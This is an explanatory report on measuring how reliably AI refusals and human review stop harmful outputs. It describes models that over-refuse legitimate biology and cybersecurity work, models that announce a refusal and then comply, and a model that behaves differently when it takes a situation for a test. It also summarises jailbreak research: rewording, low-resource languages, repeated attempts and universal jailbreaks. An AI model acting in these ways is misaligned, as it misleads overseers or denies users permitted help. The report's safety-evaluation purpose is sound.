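# Reliability of Refusals and Human Review as Safeguards Against Harmful AI Outputs

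## What refusals and human review do, and what it means to depend on them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce text, images and code on almost any subject. Increasingly, they also work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages. Some of what they can produce would hurt someone, so an organisation that builds or uses such a system has to decide which text, images, code and actions to prohibit as harmful outputs.

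Organisations often count on two safeguards to stop harmful AI outputs. One is refusal, where the model declines all or part of a request. The other is human review, where a person checks an output, an action or a flagged conversation, before or after it takes effect. Each is usually one of several safeguard layers, which are separate measures that a harmful output must pass before it can cause harm. How much an organisation depends on refusals or human review varies with the other layers it has in place.

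### The path of a request

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists the common safeguards against misuse: developers train the model to refuse, monitor conversations to catch harmful outputs before the user sees them, and try to detect and ban malicious users. OpenAI has described the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. To see how these safeguards work together, suppose a user asks Astra for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. Both a legitimate researcher and a would-be poisoner might ask this.

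The request first reaches the model, along with any standing instructions from the company running the product (the system prompt). OpenAI has trained Astra to withhold dangerous help of this kind, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the model's testing and safeguards, treats that training as one layer of defence. If the model answers anyway, the answer must still pass classifiers, which are separate automated checks that label requests, outputs or actions as allowed or not. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower one examines those and can block the answer.

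Output that passes goes to the user. If the output is an action, such as a command that an agent runs on a company's server, a further monitor checks the agent's reasoning and behaviour and can pause the work. But the monitor runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may later go through deeper automated review, and sometimes human review, and OpenAI can restrict or ban those accounts.

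The number of layers depends on the type of harm. The two classifiers in this example look for biological, chemical and cyber risks, so the model's training applies to a request for a harassing letter but the classifiers do not. The AI Security Institute also found that protection varied by type of harm across the systems it tested. Even within a single category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests when the user made no attempt to trick them.

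It can be hard to tell from the outside whether the model or a separate safeguard stopped a request. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a separate safety filter blocked 2% of the requests before the model could refuse them. In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards hand queries on some topics to a less capable model, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The claim that "the model refuses" requests on those topics could therefore be true of only one of the two products. Test results also depend on which safeguards the developer had switched on. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on Astra without the surrounding safeguards, so those scores measure the model's own behaviour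 rather than what a user of the finished product would see.

### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, which leaves it about as likely to answer a dangerous question as a harmless one. The developer then teaches it to refuse, starting by showing it requests paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning). Next, the developer has the model write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely (reinforcement learning). In refusal training, the score depends on whether the model declined when it should have. The model therefore learns a tendency to refuse, rather than a list of forbidden requests to check new ones against.

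To train its recent models, OpenAI also gives a reasoning model a request together with the written safety policy, records the model's reasoning and answer, and then trains a new model on that record with the policy text removed. The new model learns to recall the policy without being shown it.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this approach is weak because it teaches the model to judge the request when the danger lies in the answer. They gave the company's earlier o3 model two wordings of one technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, one that left the purpose open and one that sounded more like a plan. o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second, although both asked for the same information.

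Their alternative is the safe completion, an answer that helps as far as policy allows and leaves out the dangerous part. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that offers a constructive alternative. Under the new policy, the response depends on whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the user seemed to be seeking advice on wrongdoing. A question about how car thieves work may therefore get a broad overview of commonly known methods. A user who announces an intention to hurt someone still gets a refusal, even if the information alone would be allowed.

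In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader scores each response for helpfulness, *h*, and another for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores show the effect. A detailed and dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe completion with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, so the model is rewarded for finding something useful to say. But the formula can also favor breaking the policy. A very helpful answer that breaks it slightly, with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8, gets 0.72, more than the safe completion. How often that happens depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline cases.

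Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a comparison of two models that differed only in safety training, the method made answers safer on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). Safety stayed about the same on openly malicious prompts, with a small loss on those about illicit activity. Safety gains were larger when they compared GPT-5 with o3, at 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in much besides their safety training. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them were rated moderate or high in harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

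Safe completions make refusals harder to count, because a model that answers only the harmless part of a question has behaved well without refusing outright. Li and colleagues noticed that models also sometimes announced a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. They therefore classed each response by whether it delivered all, part or none of the request, regardless of what the model said it was doing.

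### Where a person can check

Human review can mean approving an action before the system carries it out, checking a draft before anyone uses it, or reading flagged conversations afterward. Approval can prevent harm if the system actually waits for the answer. Checking a draft can prevent only the harm that would come from using the draft later, such as harm from a wrong dose in a patient leaflet. It doesn't protect against a user who wanted the harmful text itself, because that user already has it.

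Reviewing conversations afterwards cannot stop outputs that have already been delivered. It limits harm mainly by preventing later ones. That may be enough for slow harms that take many stages. OpenAI is less worried about a single answer on biological weapons getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, a ban after the third conversation could still prevent the attack. This reasoning does not apply to a deleted database or an abusive image of a real person, where a single output does all the damage.

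The reviewer is often the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If the task came through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, it stops instead.

Reliance on human checking appears to be widespread. The best figures come from *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees, conducted for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology between February and May 2025. Of the 700 that used AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking of its outputs, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. Only 7% of these firms used agents, so the answers mostly describe people reading drafts. The question also combined "input" with "checking", which probably inflates the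 figures for checking. In follow-up interviews, most businesses said that a person always reviewed the outputs, but the reviewer was usually whoever had used the AI, and only a few businesses had a set procedure.

Human review of AI actions is patchier. ISACA (2026), an international association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Only 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand. Another 26% said that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, 11% said that humans step in only when something alerts them, and 20% did not know. Some respondents may share an employer, so these figures can't be read directly as shares of organisations. Both surveys recorded what respondents believe happens and did not test whether the checks catch anything.

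### When an organisation depends on a layer

An organisation depends on a layer for a given harm if nothing else would stop that harm when the layer fails. Dependence has to be judged separately for each harm, because the same system can have four layers against one harm and a single layer against another. Two invented cases illustrate this.

A gas heater retailer runs a customer chatbot on an outside developer's model. The retailer has decided that the chatbot must never explain how to bypass a heater's safety cut-off. The developer's classifiers look for weapons and hacking, and a question about a heater that keeps switching itself off doesn't resemble either. An employee reads a sample of transcripts every Friday, but nobody reviews answers before customers see them. The retailer therefore depends on the model's refusal to prevent this harm. The Friday review may reveal that the chatbot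 has been giving the advice, but a customer may already have followed it. If someone asked the same chatbot for help with a nerve agent, the retailer would not depend on the refusal alone, because the developer's classifiers would be a second safeguard.

In the second case, a small software company uses a coding agent that asks an engineer for approval before it runs any command on the live database. An engineer tells it to delete old test accounts, and the agent proposes a command that would also delete real customers. Nobody asked for anything harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse, and a classifier built to spot malicious requests has nothing to detect. The only remaining safeguard is the engineer reading the command properly. The company could end that dependence by giving the agent a login that cannot delete customer records. A nightly backup would only limit the loss to a day's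 data.

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that companies often treat the filters around a model as the main safety mechanism when they should be a backup. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in making this argument. But one question they want governance teams to ask is what happens when the filters fail, and that is the right test of dependence on any safeguard, including human review.

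### What the developer controls and what the deploying organisation controls

Most organisations that use AI did not build it. Among the businesses in DSIT's survey that used language technology, 71% had bought a ready-made system. A buyer has to accept some layers of safeguards as supplied, can configure others, and has to provide the rest.

| Layer | The developer | The deploying organisation |
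|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Trains the model and writes the policy behind its refusals | Chooses the model and writes the system prompt |
| Classifiers | Runs its own, for the harms it has chosen to cover | Can add its own for other harms |
| Approval and draft checks | May build an approval step into the product | Decides which actions must wait, and who approves or reads |
| Later detection | Reviews, restricts and bans accounts | Keeps records and watches its own users |

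Choices in the right-hand column can alter what the left-hand column provides. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own claude.ai service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, but a company using a model through the API has to write its own instructions. Monitoring can also depend on the interface. OpenAI does not apply Astra's misalignment monitor, which checks for actions outside the user's instructions, to Chat Completions, one of its older interfaces. On the newer Responses interface, the monitor can raise an alert about some kinds of request but cannot automatically pause the conversation. A business with many customers can also attach an identifier for each end user to its traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one abusive customer without affecting the rest.

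Almost nothing in the left-hand column applies to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals trained into such a model, that whoever runs it can disable any added monitors, and that the developer cannot patch weaknesses found later. An organisation running one on its own servers has whatever safeguards it builds and maintains itself.

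### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Three numbers describe how well any of these layers works, whether it is a refusal, a classifier or a person. The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that the layer stops or flags, and the remainder is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops or flags. A model's refusal of harmless requests is usually called over-refusal. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which depends on the traffic, not the layer.

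Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1%. A classifier with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 90 of the harmful requests and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 15% of the 585 requests sent to a human reviewer are harmful. If the base rate falls to 0.1%, a classifier with the same catch and false alarm rates flags 9 of the 10 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. The reviewer's job becomes much harder, because fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are now harmful.

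A high catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a system that blocked every request would catch every harmful one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested a safeguarded version of Astra for OpenAI and reported both rates. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%.

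## Measuring how reliably a model refuses ordinary harmful requests

SecureBio calculated its two figures for Astra from requests it had sorted into those the model should refuse and those it should answer. Any organisation can measure the same two figures for its own system. It does not need an attacker, because the test uses ordinary harmful requests, which ask directly and do not try to trick the model. Deliberate attacks need separate tests, and models usually do worse on them.

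### Writing the policy and the requests

Evaluators need a policy before they test a model, because an answer only counts as a failure if it breaks a rule. Organisations cannot simply borrow a policy, because what counts as safe behaviour depends on the field of use, the likely threats, the law and local norms, as *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and it changes over time. For the heater retailer's chatbot, "no dangerous advice" is too vague for two people to apply in the same way. A usable rule would forbid any explanation of how to disable, bypass or delay the safety cut-off. It would allow the chatbot to explain what the cut-off does and why it might trip, and require it to send the customer to a qualified engineer.

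The tester then writes requests in matched pairs. The harmful one might ask how to keep the heater running after the cut-off trips. The harmless one uses similar words but asks why the cut-off keeps tripping and whether it is safe to restart the heater. The model's responses to the harmless requests measure over-refusal and show whether it is reacting to the danger or only to the word "cut-off". Real transcripts are the best source of wording because staff who invent harmful requests tend to make them more explicit than customers would.

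Testers should send each request with the same system prompt and settings that customers will get, and send it more than once, because answers vary by chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable option, so a test at that setting is a poor guide to a product that runs at a higher one. If a model has a 3% chance of answering a certain harmful request, a tester who sends it once will almost certainly see a refusal. Sending it ten times raises the chance of seeing at least one failure to 26%.

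### Judging what the answer contains

The simplest way to count refusals is to search the answers for phrases such as "I can't" or "sorry". This can wrongly count an answer as a refusal, for example when a chatbot says it is sorry to hear about a broken heater. It can also miss a good safe completion, which may contain none of these phrases.

The opposite error, mistaking compliance for a refusal, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues had already noticed models announcing a refusal and then supplying what the user wanted, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar pattern in questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose, then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted such answers as failures, even though many of them discouraged drug use, whereas a phrase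 search would have counted them as refusals.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) suggests how many failures a phrase search can miss. His study classified 3,274 answers from two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, by hand. An answer counted as partial compliance if the model refused but still included meaningful information about the harmful item. GPT-4.1 gave some harmful content in 5.28% of its answers, and partial compliance accounted for 1.70 percentage points of that. A search that counted every partial answer as a refusal would therefore have missed about a third of GPT-4.1's failures and just over a fifth of GPT-4o's.

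A better grader checks the whole answer and decides whether it gave the user something the policy prohibits. People can grade a few hundred answers this way, but for thousands, testers usually use a second language model, called a judge, with written grading instructions.

The judge has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of its own, and when failures are rare its false alarms can swamp them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to harmful requests and 10 are truly harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag 9 of the 10, plus about 20 of the other 990. The tester would report a failure rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. In general, if *f* is the true failure rate, *c* the judge's catch rate and *a* its false alarm rate, the measured rate is:

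*m* = *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

A tester who knows *c* and *a* can work backwards:

*f* = (*m* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

Finding *c* and *a* requires people to grade answers. Reading all 29 flagged answers removes the false alarms. The harmful answer that the judge missed is harder to find because it is among the other 971, and a random sample of 200 would have only about a one in five chance of including it. It is more efficient to give the judge a separate set of answers that people have already graded as harmful, including many that refuse and then help, and count how many it flags. Two people should grade that set independently. If they often disagree, the policy is probably too vague, which a better judge will not fix.

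### Rewording the same request

A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) measured this for harmless requests in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*. They took 2,000 prompts from three public benchmarks, generated five rewordings of each, and kept those that passed automated checks on meaning and risk. The resulting dataset, ParaGuard, has roughly 10,000 prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B, a much older model.

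Two models with the same over-refusal rate can still behave quite differently. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. For every refusal, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and scored how differently the model had processed the refused and accepted prompts word by word. About 41% of Mistral's refusals scored above their threshold for a confusing refusal, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

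The study has weaknesses that a tester should avoid repeating. It tested responses only at temperature 0 and identified refusals by searching for phrases. Its automated check on meaning also let through some rewordings that had drifted from the original request. Its confusion score requires access to the model's internal numbers, but a deploying organisation can use a simpler measure, the share of requests whose verdict changed with the wording.

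The best evidence here on harmful requests is Heverin's study. It took 65 requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, for items such as ransom notes and malicious code, and reworded each one 25 times. The models still refused about 95% of the time. But 27.7% of the requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1 got at least partial compliance in one or more rewordings, which a tester who tried each request only once, in its original wording, would have missed.

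The failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. If each rewording had carried the same independent chance of failure, about two thirds of GPT-4o's requests and three quarters of GPT-4.1's would have failed at least once, but fewer than a third did. What the user asked for mattered more than how they phrased it. Heverin found that requests for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, failed in 16% of rewordings on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never failed. A test set made up mostly of malware requests would have made both models look much safer than they were.

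Heverin collected only one answer to each rewording, so some of the failures attributed to wording may have come from chance. Some rewordings also changed the level of detail requested, which could make a fuller answer legitimate. A tester can separate the effects of wording and chance by also sending the original wording 25 times and comparing its failure rate with that of the rewordings.

### Other languages

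Developers train models mostly on text in a few widely used languages, and refusals learned in those languages do not always carry over to others. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on translated harmful requests that included no attempt at trickery. The models were about three times as likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training text as in widely used ones. Newer models have replaced both, so the ratio itself is out of date.

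Current system cards often make it hard to tell how large the gap is now. Anthropic tests its models in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but the main results pool all seven, which could hide a serious weakness in one. A model that failed on 1% of requests in six languages and 30% in the seventh would have a pooled failure rate of about 5%. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's failures relative to Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances, and does not single out any language. The tests don't cover Polish, so a retailer with Polish-speaking customers should have a native speaker write some of the requests and check the judge's verdicts on them.

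### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but give an answer that went against its safeguards many messages later.

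Anthropic now tests for this with simulated users. Its policy experts write a persona with goals and tactics, and another Claude model plays that persona over several turns. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table shows the share of conversations that passed, with Anthropic's margins of error, first for the model on its own and then with claude.ai's system prompt.

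| Model | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, claude.ai | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not offered | 89% (± 5) | not offered |

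On single messages about self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded safely 99.3% of the time, but four in ten of the longer conversations went wrong. A buyer who saw only the first figure would miss this. The gap could arise even if the model's judgement doesn't weaken with length, because a longer conversation gives it more chances to fail. A model that handled each turn properly 99% of the time would get through 50 turns without a mistake only about 60% of the time. To find out whether length itself makes the model less reliable, a tester can put the same harmful request at the start of one conversation and at the end of a long, harmless one.

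Anthropic's reviewers saw some signs of weakening. Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In child safety conversations, it occasionally gave too much operational detail when the user claimed a protective purpose. Anthropic judged that the same detail was available in published protective literature, but encourages companies that use the API to add their own safety instructions.

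The margins are too wide to rank these models. On self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Mythos 5 scored 54%, but a margin of 14 points implies a sample of only about 50 conversations. Reliably detecting a true difference of 6 points would take roughly 1,000 conversations with each model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its description was less reassuring than the averages might suggest. It reported some regressions in how the model handled discussions of suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. Changes to the system prompt largely dealt with both, but only on claude.ai.

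### Context that makes a plain request dangerous

Asking when a clinic closes is harmless, unless the same user wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to hurt someone who works there. A test built from single messages cannot show whether a model would wrongly answer in that case, because the question looks ordinary on its own.

For Astra, OpenAI built sets of conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole exchange can. It tested the model both alone and with a separate safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. Astra did better than its predecessor on all of these sets. OpenAI also tests whether the model applies stricter limits when it knows or suspects that the user is under 18, in six areas that include eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods. These tests have to specify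 whether the user is an adult or a teenager because the right answer can depend on it.

With agents, the context includes what the system can do. OpenAI grades Astra's actions as well as its final message, since an agent could send the requested email and then decline the request in its summary. A deploying organisation can build such tests from its own records by taking a real conversation, changing one earlier message so that the last request becomes harmful, and keeping the original as a harmless comparison.

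### What the newest system cards report

Anthropic publishes the most directly comparable rates. Its single-message tests cover 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. Half of the tests use harmful requests and measure how often the model's answer avoids helping with the harm. The other half measure how often the model refuses sensitive but legitimate requests.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
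|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt affected failure rates more than the choice of model did. Adding it cut Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests by more than 90%, from 5.33% to 0.47%, but the model then refused about 1 in 300 harmless requests. A company that buys API access and writes its own prompt about heaters and delivery times should use 5.33% as the initial estimate of its failure rate and measure how far its instructions lower that rate.

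Newer models do not always refuse harmful requests more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled harmful single messages slightly less well than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that in Claude Code, its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. An organisation that upgrades its model therefore needs to test the new one on both harmful and legitimate requests, even if the developer describes it as safer overall.

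OpenAI built its benchmarks from difficult real conversations, concentrating on cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The benchmarks are useful for comparing models. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all of them except hateful content in the image tests, where the drop was not statistically significant. A buyer cannot use OpenAI's or Anthropic's rates to estimate how many harmful answers to expect in a month, because neither company chose its prompts to match the buyer's traffic.

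The over-refusal rate of a model alone can also differ greatly from that of the finished product. Fable 5 on its own refused almost no harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. But Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that the model's classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Refusals were much more common in some fields. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of tasks. Some of those were easy to overlook because the system switched to a weaker model partway through and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers should therefore record which model or filter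 produced each answer.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, although work in areas such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. After that change, the over-refusal rate from the June results was no longer correct, even though the product had the same name.

All of these rates are also reliable only if a model treats a test like real use. Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 cast some doubt on that. In 43% of the transcripts, measurements of the model's internal workings suggested that it had taken the situation for a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.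 Anthropic tried to measure the effect in an earlier model, Opus 4.6, by suppressing its internal signs of test awareness. The model then cooperated with misuse modestly more often, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The audits cover much more than refusals, so the size of the effect on a refusal test is unknown, but test awareness probably makes the results look somewhat too good. Using requests copied from real transcripts should reduce the problem, because they look less like a test.

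### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose the retailer's chatbot handles 3,000 harmful test requests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If each request has a probability *p* of failure, the probability of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result is the one that would produce no failures only 5% of the time. For large *n*, this rate is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

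| Tests with no failures | Failure rate could still be | Harmful answers per 100,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

These are upper limits at 95% confidence, and the true rate may be far lower. One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and three failures raise it to about 0.26%.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on how many harmful requests the system receives. If 200 customers a year ask the chatbot how to bypass a cut-off, it will give about one harmful answer every five years. A consumer service that receives a million harmful requests a month would give about 1,000 harmful answers each month.

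The rule holds only if the tests are independent. Ten answers to the same request are not, because some requests fail repeatedly while most never do, as Heverin's results show. If the retailer reached 3,000 by drawing ten answers to each of 300 requests, the cautious approach is to count 300 tests. A clean result then means that up to 1% of such requests could produce at least one harmful answer in ten draws. The tester learns more from new requests than from extra draws on old ones, but extra draws are still needed to find requests that fail only occasionally.

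Small failure rates also add up when people try again. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. This takes no skill, and software can resend a request 100 times in minutes.

Clustering also changes that figure. A model that always answers one harmful request in every hundred and never answers the other 99 has an average failure rate of 1%. Someone who resends the same request 100 times has a 1% chance of success, but someone who would accept any harmful answer could try different requests and would probably get one. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. An organisation should therefore report both the average failure rate per answer and the share of requests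 that failed at least once, along with how many answers it drew for each request.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot run a test as large as its own traffic. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an alternative in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A normal test records only whether each answer was harmful, but they estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny. For a specific piece of dangerous text, they could calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each successive word. For broader kinds of behaviour, they could sample many answers and count the harmful ones.

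Most requests have probabilities close to zero, and the few highest ones account for most of the danger. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of requests rises in a regular way as the set grows. If *p* is the probability for a request, they convert it to a score:

−ln(−ln *p*)

Among the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. A tester can fit a line to the highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

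For example, suppose the riskiest of 10 requests has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100 has a one in 100,000 chance. The score rises by about 0.18, from −2.63 to −2.44, with this tenfold increase in requests. If the score keeps rising at this rate, it reaches about −1.90 at 100,000 requests, which means the riskiest request has a roughly 1 in 800 chance of producing a harmful answer. An ordinary test of 100 requests would almost certainly have recorded no failures, so it would not have revealed this risk.

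Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of requests and found that the forecasts could predict failures, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, in sets up to 1,000 times the size of the original test. The method assumes that later requests will come from the same mix as the test requests. It can fail if new users arrive with different aims, or if people start looking for the requests most likely to succeed. Many buyers also cannot see the model's word probabilities, and sampling 1,000 answers to a request will rarely reveal a one-in-a-million chance of failure. These buyers can ask the developer for a forecast, but would need to check that its test requests resemble their own traffic.

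## Measuring how refusals hold up against deliberate attack

A low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that a model's refusals will hold up against a user who is determined to get a harmful answer. In an ordinary test, the tester chooses the requests and averages the results. An attacker tries many inputs, discards those that fail and reuses any that work, so the attacker's success depends on the inputs the model handles worst, not on its average performance.

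A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Testing a model without jailbreaks can make its refusals look much more reliable than they are under attack. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI risks, sent leading models plain technical requests about chemical weapons and explosives. Every model refused almost all of them, even when the team repeated each request ten times. But the team also found jailbreaks that got one of those models, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, to comply with at least three quarters of the requests in each domain.

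### Four measures of resistance

The simplest measure is the share of attempts that succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives this figure for a public contest the company ran in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, but they averaged about 133 successes each, so the overall rate understates what a skilled attacker can do.

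A success rate also doesn't show whether the successes have anything in common. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who tests safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes a one-off harmful remark from a universal jailbreak. He compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information. Such a jailbreak matters most for harmful tasks that require many answers, such as building a weapon.

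The other two measures are the expert hours and the money needed to find a universal jailbreak. Each of the four measures can inform different decisions.

| Measure | Decisions it can inform | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | Whether a new version is weaker than the old one; how many attempts to allow before restricting an account | Whether one method works on many requests |
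| Whether testers found a universal jailbreak | Whether to rely on refusals against harms that need many answers | How hard the testers had to look |
| Expert hours to find one | Whether defences are improving; whether monitoring has time to notice an attacker | How easily other people can reuse it |
| Money to find one | Which of several models to buy; which attackers the cost might deter | Attacks outside the tester's toolkit |

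In its chemical weapons test, Gray Swan puts the chance of a successful attack on GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer banned the account after ten attempts, that chance would fall to 13%, provided the attacker could not open another account.

### Hours of expert effort

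The AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, which worked on 98% of requests. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack, which worked on 89% of requests.

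The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The defences clearly improved, but the ratio is less informative than it looks. Somebody else had already discovered the weakness in the first system, so the ratio compares the time needed to apply a known attack with the time needed to invent one. The ratio also rests on one result per system from a single team, and Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

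The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But a novice who obtains a finished jailbreak can skip the seven hours of work it took to develop. Once a jailbreak exists, protection depends on how widely it spreads and how quickly the developer blocks it. For Astra, OpenAI promised a round-the-clock programme to investigate and address new findings.

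By December 2025, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Strong systems therefore differed from weak ones in how much effort it took to find a universal jailbreak. Finding one for biological misuse took about 30 minutes on one recent model and five hours on another from a different developer.

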